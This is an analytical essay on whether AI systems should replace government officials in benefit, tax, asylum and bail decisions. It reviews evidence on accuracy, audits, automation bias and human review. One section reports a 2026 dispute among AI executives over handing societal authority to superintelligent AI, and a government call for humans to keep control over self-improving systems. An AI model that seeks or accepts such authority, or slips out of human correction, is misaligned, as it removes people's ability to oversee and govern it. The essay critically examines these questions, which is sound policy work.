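If software decided every disability claim for ten years, the agency might have nobody left who could tell whether the software was deciding well. In a court case over home care in Arkansas, officials admitted that in many instances they lacked the expertise to detect errors in their own system, which was fairly crude. A more reliable system would probably worsen the loss of skill, because errors would be rarer and managers would see less reason to keep paying people who could find them.

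Schmitz and Bryson say that staff who work with AI must be able to verify that it functions correctly, and that there must be enough of them to cope with crises and turnover. They also worry about depending on a supplier, which might go bankrupt, lose interest in the product or use the state's dependence as leverage. Attacks are a further risk. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the speed and nature of an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, suggested that AI tools had enabled it. If such an attack disabled an automated system, claimants would need people who still knew how to decide a claim.

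In principle, automated decisions are easier to audit than human ones, because an agency can rerun thousands of old claims overnight, with or without changes to the facts. Caputo adds that one evaluation of a system can support many decisions, so the cost of oversight needn't rise as fast as the number of cases.

Decisions made by human officials are often hard to inspect too. When the US government revised one number in its air quality standard for fine particles, the process took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble. Caputo thinks AI could help courts, Congress and the public search such records and find the assumptions that matter, making government easier to understand as well as more capable.

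Agencies may not use AI in this way. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact, while the government was cutting its expert workforce. An audit needs someone who can recognize a good decision. If the auditors rely on an AI model trained on the same records as the one they are checking, both models may make the same mistake. Checking a system takes fewer experts than deciding every claim, but those experts need regular practice on real cases. A finance ministry may see that practice as paying twice for the same work.

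A related worry is automation bias. In 2020, Huq found no strong evidence of it for machine learning, and suggested frequent audits as a remedy, arguing that relying on individual claimants to challenge bad decisions would be too erratic. That argument for audits has held up well, but an agency without experts can't carry out frequent audits.

### Social effects and individual rights

The worry about automation bias falls under Huq's fourth possible ground for a right to a human decision, which concerns effects beyond the individual case. Another such effect is that machines make state power easier to use. A tax office with 500 inspectors has to choose whom to investigate, while one with a good enough system could investigate everybody. Huq's example is the armed drone. If keeping a person in the process meant fewer strikes without seriously harming the war effort, there might be a duty to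 keep one. But involving a person also slows down useful work, such as paying benefits, so the value of the delay depends on what the state is doing.

Machine learning may also give more power to organisations that are already powerful, because they hold the data and the computers. Huq shares this concern but doubts that an individual right would help. Decades of experience with the rights of criminal defendants suggest that a state blocked in one procedure finds another way to exert pressure. Privacy rules based on consent have done little for internet users, who often give up their data for small rewards. Huq thinks breaking up concentrations of power or sharing out the gains would be more direct.

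Automating decisions may also stop the law from developing. Officials and tribunals often work out what a vague phrase means one case at a time, and their published reasons guide later cases. A learned system can refine how it classifies claims without revealing the new rule. Huq accepts that this problem could justify keeping people in some decisions, but other bodies could publish the guidance instead.

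Huq concludes that human decisions can be a useful part of an institution's design, though not an essential one, and that "right" is a poor word for this. The conclusion is sound for individual claims. If 95 percent of claimants chose the machine because it was faster, a right to opt out would do little to keep a large and varied staff in the agency. But a legislature could still require human decisions for the public's sake, just as it requires public trials even when a defendant would prefer privacy. It would then have to justify any extra errors to the claimants who suffer them, and show that a less burdensome safeguard would not be enough.

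### The dispute of November 2026 over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about a much larger transfer of power. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, describes a belief among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view apply the argument from fewer errors to society as a whole. They compare the change to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive far less once the figures show that a machine drives more safely.

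According to the report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases". The report also cites his remark that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

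Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared the first to autocracy, which would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...".

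Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Axios stood by its original story. Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). The dispute continued into December, when Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that readers could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing.

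In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the AI industry largely expects AI to take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He called this a "silent consensus" and urged people to reject it. He said people share it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't show that a government would be justified in giving AI that control.

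Amodei's distinction is useful but leaves unclear where administrative decisions belong. Checking the warehouse worker's wages against a fixed limit looks like a task, but refusing her benefit uses public power, which looks more like governing. One reasonable test is how much the law has already settled. People have still made the political choice if the legislature has fixed the earnings limit and the machine only applies it. But a machine that decides how much doubt should count against a claimant has begun to make policy, even though it handles one file at a time.

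On 30 November Burnham called on all countries to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), concerns the most advanced models, especially AI that could improve itself without human direction, and doesn't mention automated decisions on benefits. One of its four proposed guardrails is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.

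Officials can have control in this sense without considering every claim. British law already allows many automated decisions, and a minister could defend them under Burnham's principle if officials could stop the system and reverse its results. Officials would also have to notice when something was wrong, which requires people who still know how to decide a claim.

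## Comparisons of AI and officials on accuracy

To show that an AI system makes fewer errors than officials, an agency has to give both the same cases and check their answers against correct answers determined independently. Hardly anyone has done this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that AI models score 60 to 90 percent on evaluations of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, but an agency can't tell from these scores whether a model is more accurate than its staff.

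### Finding the right answer

A bound decision has a right answer, though it may take work to find. The United States routinely does this work for its food assistance scheme, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). Chohlas-Wood (2026) explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* that state administrators draw a random sample of recipient households each month. Auditors then review each file, re-interview the household and gather new information, so they know more than the caseworker did. The sample includes ordinary cases as well as disputed ones.

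Appeals are a much poorer yardstick, because they cover only contested refusals and often turn on new evidence.

Discretionary decisions may have no right answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares the sentences that AI models and 123 retired judges gave for two fictional crimes. The models' sentences varied less than the judges'. Because the correct sentence is unclear, the study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence. It could therefore show how closely the models agreed with the judges, but not whether they improved on them.

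Even for bound decisions, a test's answer key can be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) checked nine public tests of whether AI systems apply written rules correctly. In one tax test, the form required entering zero if a subtraction came out negative, but the program that produced the answer key ignored this rule. Correcting the program changed 27 of 300 answers. In one of these cases, a model had been marked wrong for answering that a taxpayer owed $703, because the faulty program had calculated a refund of $387. Another test deleted decimal points before scoring, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Correcting that raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

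Such mistakes can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Xiao and Cai found a program that counted one dependant twice and left out the taxpayer's own allowance, which gave the right total by accident. An agency therefore has to check its test about as carefully as it checks the system.

### An example with 100,000 claims

Suppose an agency has a perfect answer key for 100,000 benefit claims and tries both its officials and a machine on them.

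| | Officials | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| Wrongful grants | 7,000 | 500 |
| All errors | 12,000 | 6,000 |

The machine halves the number of errors but refuses 500 more people who qualify. Let a wrongful refusal do *w* times as much harm as a wrongful grant. The officials' errors then do 5,000*w* + 7,000 units of harm, and the machine's do 5,500*w* + 500. The machine does more harm if

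5,500*w* + 500 > 5,000*w* + 7,000

500*w* > 6,500

*w* > 13.

The agency should keep its officials if a wrongful refusal is more than 13 times as bad as a wrongful grant, and prefer the machine if it is less. Few people would put the figure above 13 for a fishing permit, but some would for a disability benefit, because a family wrongly refused one can lose its home, while a wrongful grant costs each taxpayer a tiny sum.

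The agency may be able to avoid this argument. Suppose the machine scores each claim, and lowering the cut-off would let it approve 1,000 of the people it wrongly refused but would also add 3,000 wrongful grants. It would then make 4,500 wrongful refusals and 3,500 wrongful grants. This would be 2,000 more errors than before, but fewer of each kind than the officials make, so the machine would do less harm whatever the value of *w*.

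The agency could easily misjudge the original machine if it used a worse measure of accuracy. If a fifth of the people it wrongly refuses appeal and win, the appeal records will show 1,000 errors by officials and 1,100 by the machine, so the machine will look slightly worse. Those records leave out all wrongful grants. If auditors check only people who receive the benefit, they will find 7,000 wrongful grants by officials and 500 by the machine, so officials will appear to make 14 times as many errors, but the auditors will miss all wrongful refusals.

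### Outcomes that nobody observes

The selective labels problem arises when an agency learns how a case turned out only if officials decided it one way. A benefits agency can check later whether the people it pays really qualify, but it usually has no reason to find out whether the people it refused did. A system trained and tested on these records could learn a great deal about wrongful grants and almost nothing about wrongful refusals.

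Bail decisions have the same problem. American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, partly by predicting whether they will commit a crime. The records show what released defendants did, but nobody can know what those who were jailed would have done if released.

Records can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, but researchers can partly get around this if cases are assigned to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Researchers can use an algorithm to pick ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90. The records show what those ten did after their release, so researchers can compare the algorithm's choices with the strict judge's results. This method can test choices about whom to jail among people whom some judge released, but it provides little evidence about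 people whom every judge would jail.

In the best-known study of bail, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that an algorithm could cut jailing by up to 42 percent with no change in crime. According to Coglianese and Lai, it could also reduce crime substantially without jailing more people. These estimates came from past cases, and the algorithm was a statistical model built for one prediction, well before today's language models. The study is still strong evidence that judges predict badly, but it is weaker evidence about benefits or tax decisions, where officials have to establish current facts and apply a rule to them.

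A benefits agency can draw a random sample of refused claims and investigate them as thoroughly as SNAP's auditors investigate paid ones, which is a simpler remedy than the bail researchers had.

### Calibration

Many systems give each claim a probability of qualifying. They are calibrated if those probabilities match how often claims qualify, so that about 50 of every 1,000 claims scored at 5 percent qualify.

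Calibration matters most when a wrongful refusal is much worse than a wrongful grant. Suppose it is *w* times as bad, and a claim qualifies with probability *p*. Refusing the claim does expected harm of *pw* and granting it does expected harm of 1 − *p*, so refusing does less harm only if *p* is below 1/(1 + *w*). The agency should therefore refuse claims that score below 50 percent if both errors are equally bad, but only those that score below about 7 percent if a wrongful refusal is 13 times as bad.

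The agency then depends on the accuracy of scores near the bottom of the scale. If 20 percent of claimants scored at 5 percent are in fact eligible, it will refuse 200 eligible people in every 1,000 such claims, not the 50 it expects. Most statutes set their own standard of proof and wouldn't let an agency approve everyone above 7 percent, but an agency could use that figure to choose which claims a person should see.

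Asylum law sets a low threshold, because a refugee has to show a "real risk" of persecution, not that persecution is likely. An article on Verfassungsblog argues that current AI models judge such low probabilities poorly in individual cases, and that developers have generally built language models to guess rather than admit uncertainty. Better models may overcome this, but that would be hard to prove, because if a country lets someone stay, nobody finds out what would have happened to them at home.

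A system can also be right on average and still treat individuals unpredictably. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), Lin had 880 language-model raters from 11 open models score 189 interviews for depression. The choice of model explained 30.0 percent of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained only 10.5 percent. Adjusting the scores using 40 people whose questionnaire results were known raised accuracy from about 60 to 75 percent, but the raters still reached different decisions about one person in five. The strongest current models might agree more often, but an agency buying a system to assess mental illness should find out how many claimants would get a different answer from a rival product.

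### Language models and federal judges

Two experiments by Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the researcher Shivam Saran are among the few that give people and machines the same legal problem. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reused an appeal that other researchers had put to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The appeal concerned a general convicted of helping an army that committed war crimes. The earlier researchers varied whether the general seemed sympathetic and whether a precedent supported the conviction.

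Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 25 times on each of the four versions. Like the students, it mostly followed the precedent and ignored the general's character, while the judges did roughly the opposite. When the precedent supported convicting a sympathetic general, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time and the judges did so 40 percent of the time. However, the precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so the judges were free to reject it.

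Their second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case and a newer model, GPT-5. Two friends from one state have a car accident in another, and the injured passenger sues the driver. The passenger's pain and suffering is worth $750,000, but one state caps such damages at $250,000, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. In half of the versions, the case is heard in Wyoming, which has a firm rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. In the others, it is heard in South Dakota, which has a looser standard of applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers who designed the case took that to be the friends' home state.

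GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, while 61 federal judges followed the law 52 percent of the time. The judges seem to have disliked the cap, since they applied it in 31 percent of cases when the law called for it in 46 percent.

Posner and Saran doubt that every one of these departures was an error, since South Dakota's standard may allow a judge to give more weight to the place of the accident. If so, the gap between GPT-5 and the judges would be smaller, but it would not disappear. In one version of the Wyoming case, two-thirds of the judges departed from a rule that gives them no such discretion, although only a few judges saw each version.

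This is the clearest evidence so far that a current model can apply a legal rule more faithfully than experienced professionals, but it is narrow. The judges and GPT-5 worked from the same agreed facts, whereas officials spend much of their time establishing the facts. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks. The 200 runs were repeated attempts at eight versions of one case, so they show that GPT-5 handles this problem reliably but are weak evidence of how it would handle others. Posner and Saran are now working on a study of real cases.

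### One system, one mistake

Another model in the same experiment, GPT-4.1, followed the law half the time, close to the judges' 52 percent, but it got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, perhaps because it always applied the law of the parties' home state. If Wyoming had used GPT-4.1 for these cases, every decision there would have been wrong, whereas human judges would have decided some of them correctly.

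A single system repeats its mistake in every similar case, and a random test can miss it. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 claims involve an unusual type of pension that the machine always misreads. A random sample of 1,000 claims would contain one of them on average, but would have a 37 percent chance of containing none. The agency could then report a very low error rate and still refuse all 100 people. In addition to random sampling, the agency needs to test rare kinds of claim separately.

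A second model may be a weaker check than it seems. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested several models on 172 medical exam questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol disagreed with the answer key on only one question, and at least four other models also disagreed with the key on that question. Either the models shared a mistake or the key, which dates from 2011–2012, was wrong, and their agreement can't show which. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests models on questions about SNAP, found that strong and weak models generally struggled with the same stages of the process. An agency learns less when two models agree on a claim than when two examiners reach the same view separately.

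### How often officials are wrong

Few agencies know how often their officials make mistakes. SNAP has the best published figure. Its national payment error rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, as Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

The 10.62 percent rate is the dollars that states overpaid plus the dollars they underpaid, divided by all the benefits they issued, so it isn't the share of cases that caseworkers decided wrongly. If 100 households each receive $300 a month, a 10.62 percent rate means $3,186 in errors a month. States could reach about that sum by paying 11 households that should have received nothing, or by getting 53 households' payments wrong by $60 each. The rate excludes small errors, and the threshold was $56 in the 2024 fiscal year.

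The rate also leaves out people who qualified and got nothing, whom the government measures separately. Some of the errors aren't the caseworker's fault. If a household never mentions a second job, the file may contain no sign of it, and a machine reading the same file would make the same mistake. In simulating how AI could help reviewers find payment errors, Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI would miss errors like these but flag 80 percent of those visible in a file. The simulation's cost results are therefore not evidence that any real system is that accurate.

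When nobody has checked officials' decisions for accuracy, the disagreements between officials still show the minimum number of errors they made. If two officials reach opposite results on a claim that has one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30 of 100 such claims, they made at least 30 errors between them, an average of 15 each. The total is higher if they are both wrong on any of the other 70.

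Asylum officials disagree a great deal. Chen and Eagel's results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on who hears the case, though some of the variation may come from facts missing from the data. A 2023 LSE blog post on asylum appeals quotes the federal judge Richard Posner's complaint that immigration decisions had "fallen below the minimum standards of legal justice", but Posner saw only the cases that people appealed. Neither source gives an error rate that an agency could compare with a machine's. Together, though, they suggest that officials decide asylum cases poorly enough that a machine could do better.

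### Tax returns

Tax is the area where AI is most likely to be reliable, because the law fixes the amount once the facts are known. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tested AI models on whole American tax returns, and the best model of mid-2025 calculated fewer than a third correctly. The models used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic mistakes and misjudged eligibility.

By October 2026, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had found a much more accurate method. They used 51 returns that accountants had written for a newer version of the same test. GPT-6 got 38 percent of returns entirely right when it worked out the tax directly, and 66 percent when it could search the web. The researchers then had it turn the official forms and instructions into a computer program, try the program on a separate set of returns, and rewrite the parts that gave wrong answers. The finished program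 got every test return right.

The method's accuracy depends on the model, since the same procedure with Claude Fable 5.1 produced a program that got 72.5 percent of returns right. Fifty-one returns are also too few to prove that a program never fails. A program that gets one return in 20 wrong would still have about a 7 percent chance of getting all 51 right.

In this design, a fixed program assesses the tax using conditions that a language model wrote and that officials can read and correct. An authority could therefore benefit from a learned system without letting it decide any cases. This might suit a country such as Finland, which wants to be able to check an automated process against the statute.

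Real taxpayers also leave things out. Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab* tests how models handle this with 55 invented cases. The model starts with only some of the facts and has to get the rest from a simulated taxpayer who answers only the exact question asked. Claude Opus 5.5 most often got every key entry on the return right, in 64.0 percent of cases, while Claude Fable 5.1 most often got the final result right, in 81.8 percent. Opus 5.5's mistakes clustered, and its error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was more than five times its average.

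No accountant or tax official took the TaxLab test, so it is unclear whether a person would score higher or lower than 64 percent in the same 30 minutes. Together, the two studies suggest that AI has nearly mastered tax arithmetic but still has trouble finding out the taxpayer's circumstances.

### Benefits and disability

The same difficulty arises with government benefits. Vals AI had SNAP experts set marking criteria for 459 questions that applicants might ask, such as whether they must report a cut in their working hours. As of October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.93 percent. In an earlier round, models averaged 28.2 percent when they had to answer immediately and 52.7 percent when they could ask questions first. Web search alone raised the average to only 32.7 percent.

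These scores measure advice to applicants, not decisions, and no caseworkers answered the questions for comparison. The scores may also understate what a model could do inside an agency, because all the models did badly when the answer depended on a local office's procedures. Those procedures are often unpublished, but the agency could give them to its own system.

A system that is usually right about who qualifies may still get the amount wrong. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on private insurance claims. The models correctly decided whether to pay in 74 to 80 percent of claims, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48 to 73 percent. An agency that tested only for eligibility would miss errors in the amount, which make up part of SNAP's error rate.

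For disability, the main obstacle is again the standard for judging accuracy. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models invented descriptions of people with conditions such as autism and ADHD. For each description, they asked a question that Polish disability boards use: does the person need constant or long-term help because of a greatly limited ability to live independently? A yes can bring the family significant support.

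Out of ten cases, the psychologists answered yes in 5.4 on average, the physicians in 3.7 and the models in 3.6. The two professions gave similar ratings of how well the people functioned, so they disagreed mainly about what the legal test means. Under Polish rules, the test is whether someone can meet their "basic life needs". Most physicians took this to mean things like eating, washing and getting dressed, while most psychologists included communication and relationships. The models' interpretation was generally the same as the physicians'.

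If each case has one right answer, these figures mean that a typical physician and psychologist disagree on at least 17 percent of cases, so their average error rate is at least 8 percent. But the study can't show whose errors they are. A model that refuses people as often as physicians do is accurate if the physicians interpret the law correctly, but it wrongly refuses many people if the psychologists' interpretation is the correct one. A court or legislature would have to define "basic life needs" before anyone could test a model. An agency could then put that definition in the model's instructions, which Wodziński and colleagues did not try.

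The evidence on claims like the American warehouse worker's has a similar gap, because no published test compares current models with disability examiners on real files for which someone has independently established the right answer.

### Immigration and asylum

There is least evidence about the decisions in which a mistake can do the most harm. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 10,000 pairs of invented immigrants, asked which of each pair the United States should admit, and compared the answers with people's answers in an earlier survey experiment. The models' preferences were broadly similar to people's. Both favored applicants with more education, for example. GPT-4 almost always rejected applicants who had once entered the country illegally, while people did so far less consistently. Both models also showed biases about nationality.

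This experiment measured preferences rather than accuracy, since no law specified whom the models or the people should choose, and so no choice could be right or wrong. Both models are also long out of date. The experiment does show that a model can apply a moderate human preference almost as a fixed rule.

*LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions* (Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 open models could read asylum decisions that officials had already written and label how each one dealt with the applicant's credibility. This is easier than judging the applicant's credibility, and the labels were still imperfect and inconsistent, so the result gives no support to automating the decision itself. It also doesn't show that the strongest current models would fail, because nobody has tested them on deciding asylum claims against a sound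 standard.

### Where current models meet the premise

The premise that a machine makes fewer errors than officials is closest to proven for calculations and clear rules once the facts are settled. A tested program can calculate tax from complete information almost without error, and GPT-5 applied a plain rule more faithfully than federal judges. Neither study used administrative officials. That matters less for tax, because officials could hardly do better than a program that makes almost no errors, and SNAP's auditors regularly find wages that caseworkers have entered incorrectly. An agency could reasonably rely on software for the warehouse worker's earnings check, provided that her wage record is right.

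The premise is plausible but unproven for bound decisions that involve reading documents and asking questions, such as most benefit claims and incomplete tax returns. Models still make many mistakes on these tasks, and nobody has measured how often officials would make mistakes on the same tasks. The tax results improved so quickly that scores from even a few months ago may not reliably predict the performance of the next system an agency could buy.

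The premise that AI is more accurate than officials remains untested for disability assessments and asylum claims. Human decisions in these areas are inconsistent enough that a machine might well improve on them, which is a reason to run the test but doesn't replace it. For discretionary decisions, researchers can test whether a model stays within the law, treats like cases alike and follows published priorities, but they can't show that it chooses more accurately between two lawful outcomes.

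A proper test could build on SNAP's existing audits. Auditors could add a random sample of refused applications to the paid cases they already investigate, and an AI system could decide the same cases using the information the caseworkers had. If the auditors reached their own answers without seeing the AI's, they could count the wrongful refusals and wrongful grants made by both the caseworkers and the AI.

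## Experiments on whether human review improves decisions

If such a test showed that the system made fewer errors than the caseworkers, the agency could still have a caseworker check every result before it took effect. Whether that would help depends on how well people can tell the system's errors from its correct results.

### How good a reviewer has to be

As before, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *s* the share of its correct results that they wrongly overturn. The error rate after review is

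*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

This is lower than *e* only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. The table shows this condition for an agency with 100,000 claims whose reviewers correct 30 percent of the system's errors.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Correct results reviewers can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 of 94,000 (1.9%) |
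| 1% | 1,000 | 300 | 300 of 99,000 (0.3%) |

Suppose the reviewers overturn only 1 percent of correct results. With the first system, their review reduces errors from 6,000 to 5,140. If the agency then buys the second system and keeps the same reviewers, their review increases errors from 1,000 to 1,690.

When a system is wrong in 6 percent of cases, human review reduces errors only if reviewers are more than about 16 times as likely to correct a wrong result as to overturn a right one. When it is wrong in 1 percent, they must be more than 99 times as likely. A reviewer who overturns yes-or-no decisions at random is as likely to overturn a right one as a wrong one, and so reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

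The formula counts all errors equally, so an agency that considers wrongful refusals worse would have to give them more weight. The values of *c* and *s* depend on how people behave in practice, which only experiments can show.

### People and AI working together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse by 0.23 than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

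When people were better than the AI, people and AI together outperformed people alone by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, the two together fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

One set of experiments used the same design to compare people, an AI, and people with the AI's help on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with its help 69 percent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent, and people with its help 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI if they are good at the task, but not if they are worse at it than the AI.

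The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, though the data could not rule out a gain of zero. Granting or refusing a benefit is a choice between fixed options, while writing the letter that explains the decision is closer to creation. An examiner might therefore improve the letter but make the decision worse.

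Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, for which AI agents found and analysed 420 papers. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report that people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers test the AI by itself. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average poorly predicts the result at any one agency. But the same pattern has now appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of studies.

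### Trials with professionals

The trial closest to benefits work involved 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles, who help people apply for SNAP food assistance but don't decide their claims. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave each of them 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. Caseworkers who worked alone got 49 percent right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53 to 100 percent.

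When the chatbot's suggestions were 96 to 100 percent accurate, caseworkers got 76 percent right. The chatbot had helped them a great deal, but they would have scored at least 20 points higher by copying its suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" because once the chatbot's accuracy passed about 80 percent, the caseworkers' accuracy stopped keeping pace with it.

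The trial also gives rough values for the formula. On the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, those caseworkers still answered correctly about 19 percent of the time. When the suggestion was right, caseworkers answered wrongly about 27 percent of the time. Reviewers with those rates would reduce errors only if the system were wrong in nearly 60 percent of cases or more.

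Those numbers exaggerate the problem for a benefits agency. Most of the 35 questions were hard, the researchers had asked caseworkers not to look anything up, and correcting a wrong suggestion meant finding the right answer among four or five. Government eligibility workers also have more training in SNAP and fewer other programmes to learn. They should do better, but to improve on a system that errs in 1 percent of cases, they would have to do more than 100 times better.

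*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied real bail decisions in a large city on the US east coast, where judges receive an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and often override it. The study compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than chance.

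The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, but several estimation methods gave similar results.

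*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in only some cases, chosen at random. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the tool every time would have produced worse decisions than the judge made, because it would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on more people. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have produced worse decisions.

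The judge was therefore right to resist the tool. Because the Dane County tool wasn't more accurate than the judge, this trial doesn't weaken the case against reviewing a system that is. But it does show that it would be risky for an agency to drop review based on a supplier's claims or results from another city.

Review may also fail to stop discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, researchers at the European Commission and a Spanish university, had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with either fair or biased advice from an AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether it was fair or biased. The EU Policy Lab's (2025) report on the study adds that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. Changing the system therefore reduced some bias that human oversight had not prevented.

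### Automation bias and unwarranted overriding

Automation bias lowers *c* in two ways. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the system raised no alert, or may follow a wrong result even though other evidence contradicts it. An examiner would make the second mistake by signing the warehouse worker's refusal while her surgeon's contrary report was open on the screen.

The opposite mistake is to override a correct result, which raises *s*. One cause is algorithm aversion, which *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes as discounting an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even when it still outperforms the human alternative. Prejudice can be another cause. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a sentencing study in which age, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

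The same people can accept wrong suggestions and reject right ones. The caseworkers in Los Angeles did both many times, and their impressions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy. Whether they agreed with it depended mainly on how inclined they were to agree in general.

Warning reviewers to be more sceptical is therefore unlikely to be enough, because they may reject more correct results as well as more wrong ones. If a system makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 claims, catching another tenth of the errors corrects 100 decisions, but overturning one more in every 1,000 correct results adds 99 errors. Reviewers need to get better at telling correct results from wrong ones, which is much harder to teach than scepticism.

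### Green's case against oversight policies

Governments have relied on human review without much evidence that it works. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that the research supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at judging the quality of an algorithm's output and usually override it in harmful ways.

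Green's second objection is that such policies make flawed tools look safe. Officials can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than people, then answer any criticism of it by saying that a person makes the final decision. That person also takes the blame when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed sloppy detective work. Green considered the people who had chosen to use such a system most responsible.

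Green argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and win public approval. If a tool needs frequent overrides to be safe, Green thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it. Green does not conclude that machines should decide alone.

If somebody has properly tested a highly reliable system, the worry about legitimising bad tools mostly no longer applies, but the worry about reviewers becomes more serious. Green points to one of the "ironies of automation", in which organisations adopt a machine because it outperforms their staff and then ask the same staff to check its work. Green is a critic of government algorithms, but this argument also undermines one of the main reasons for having a person approve every decision.

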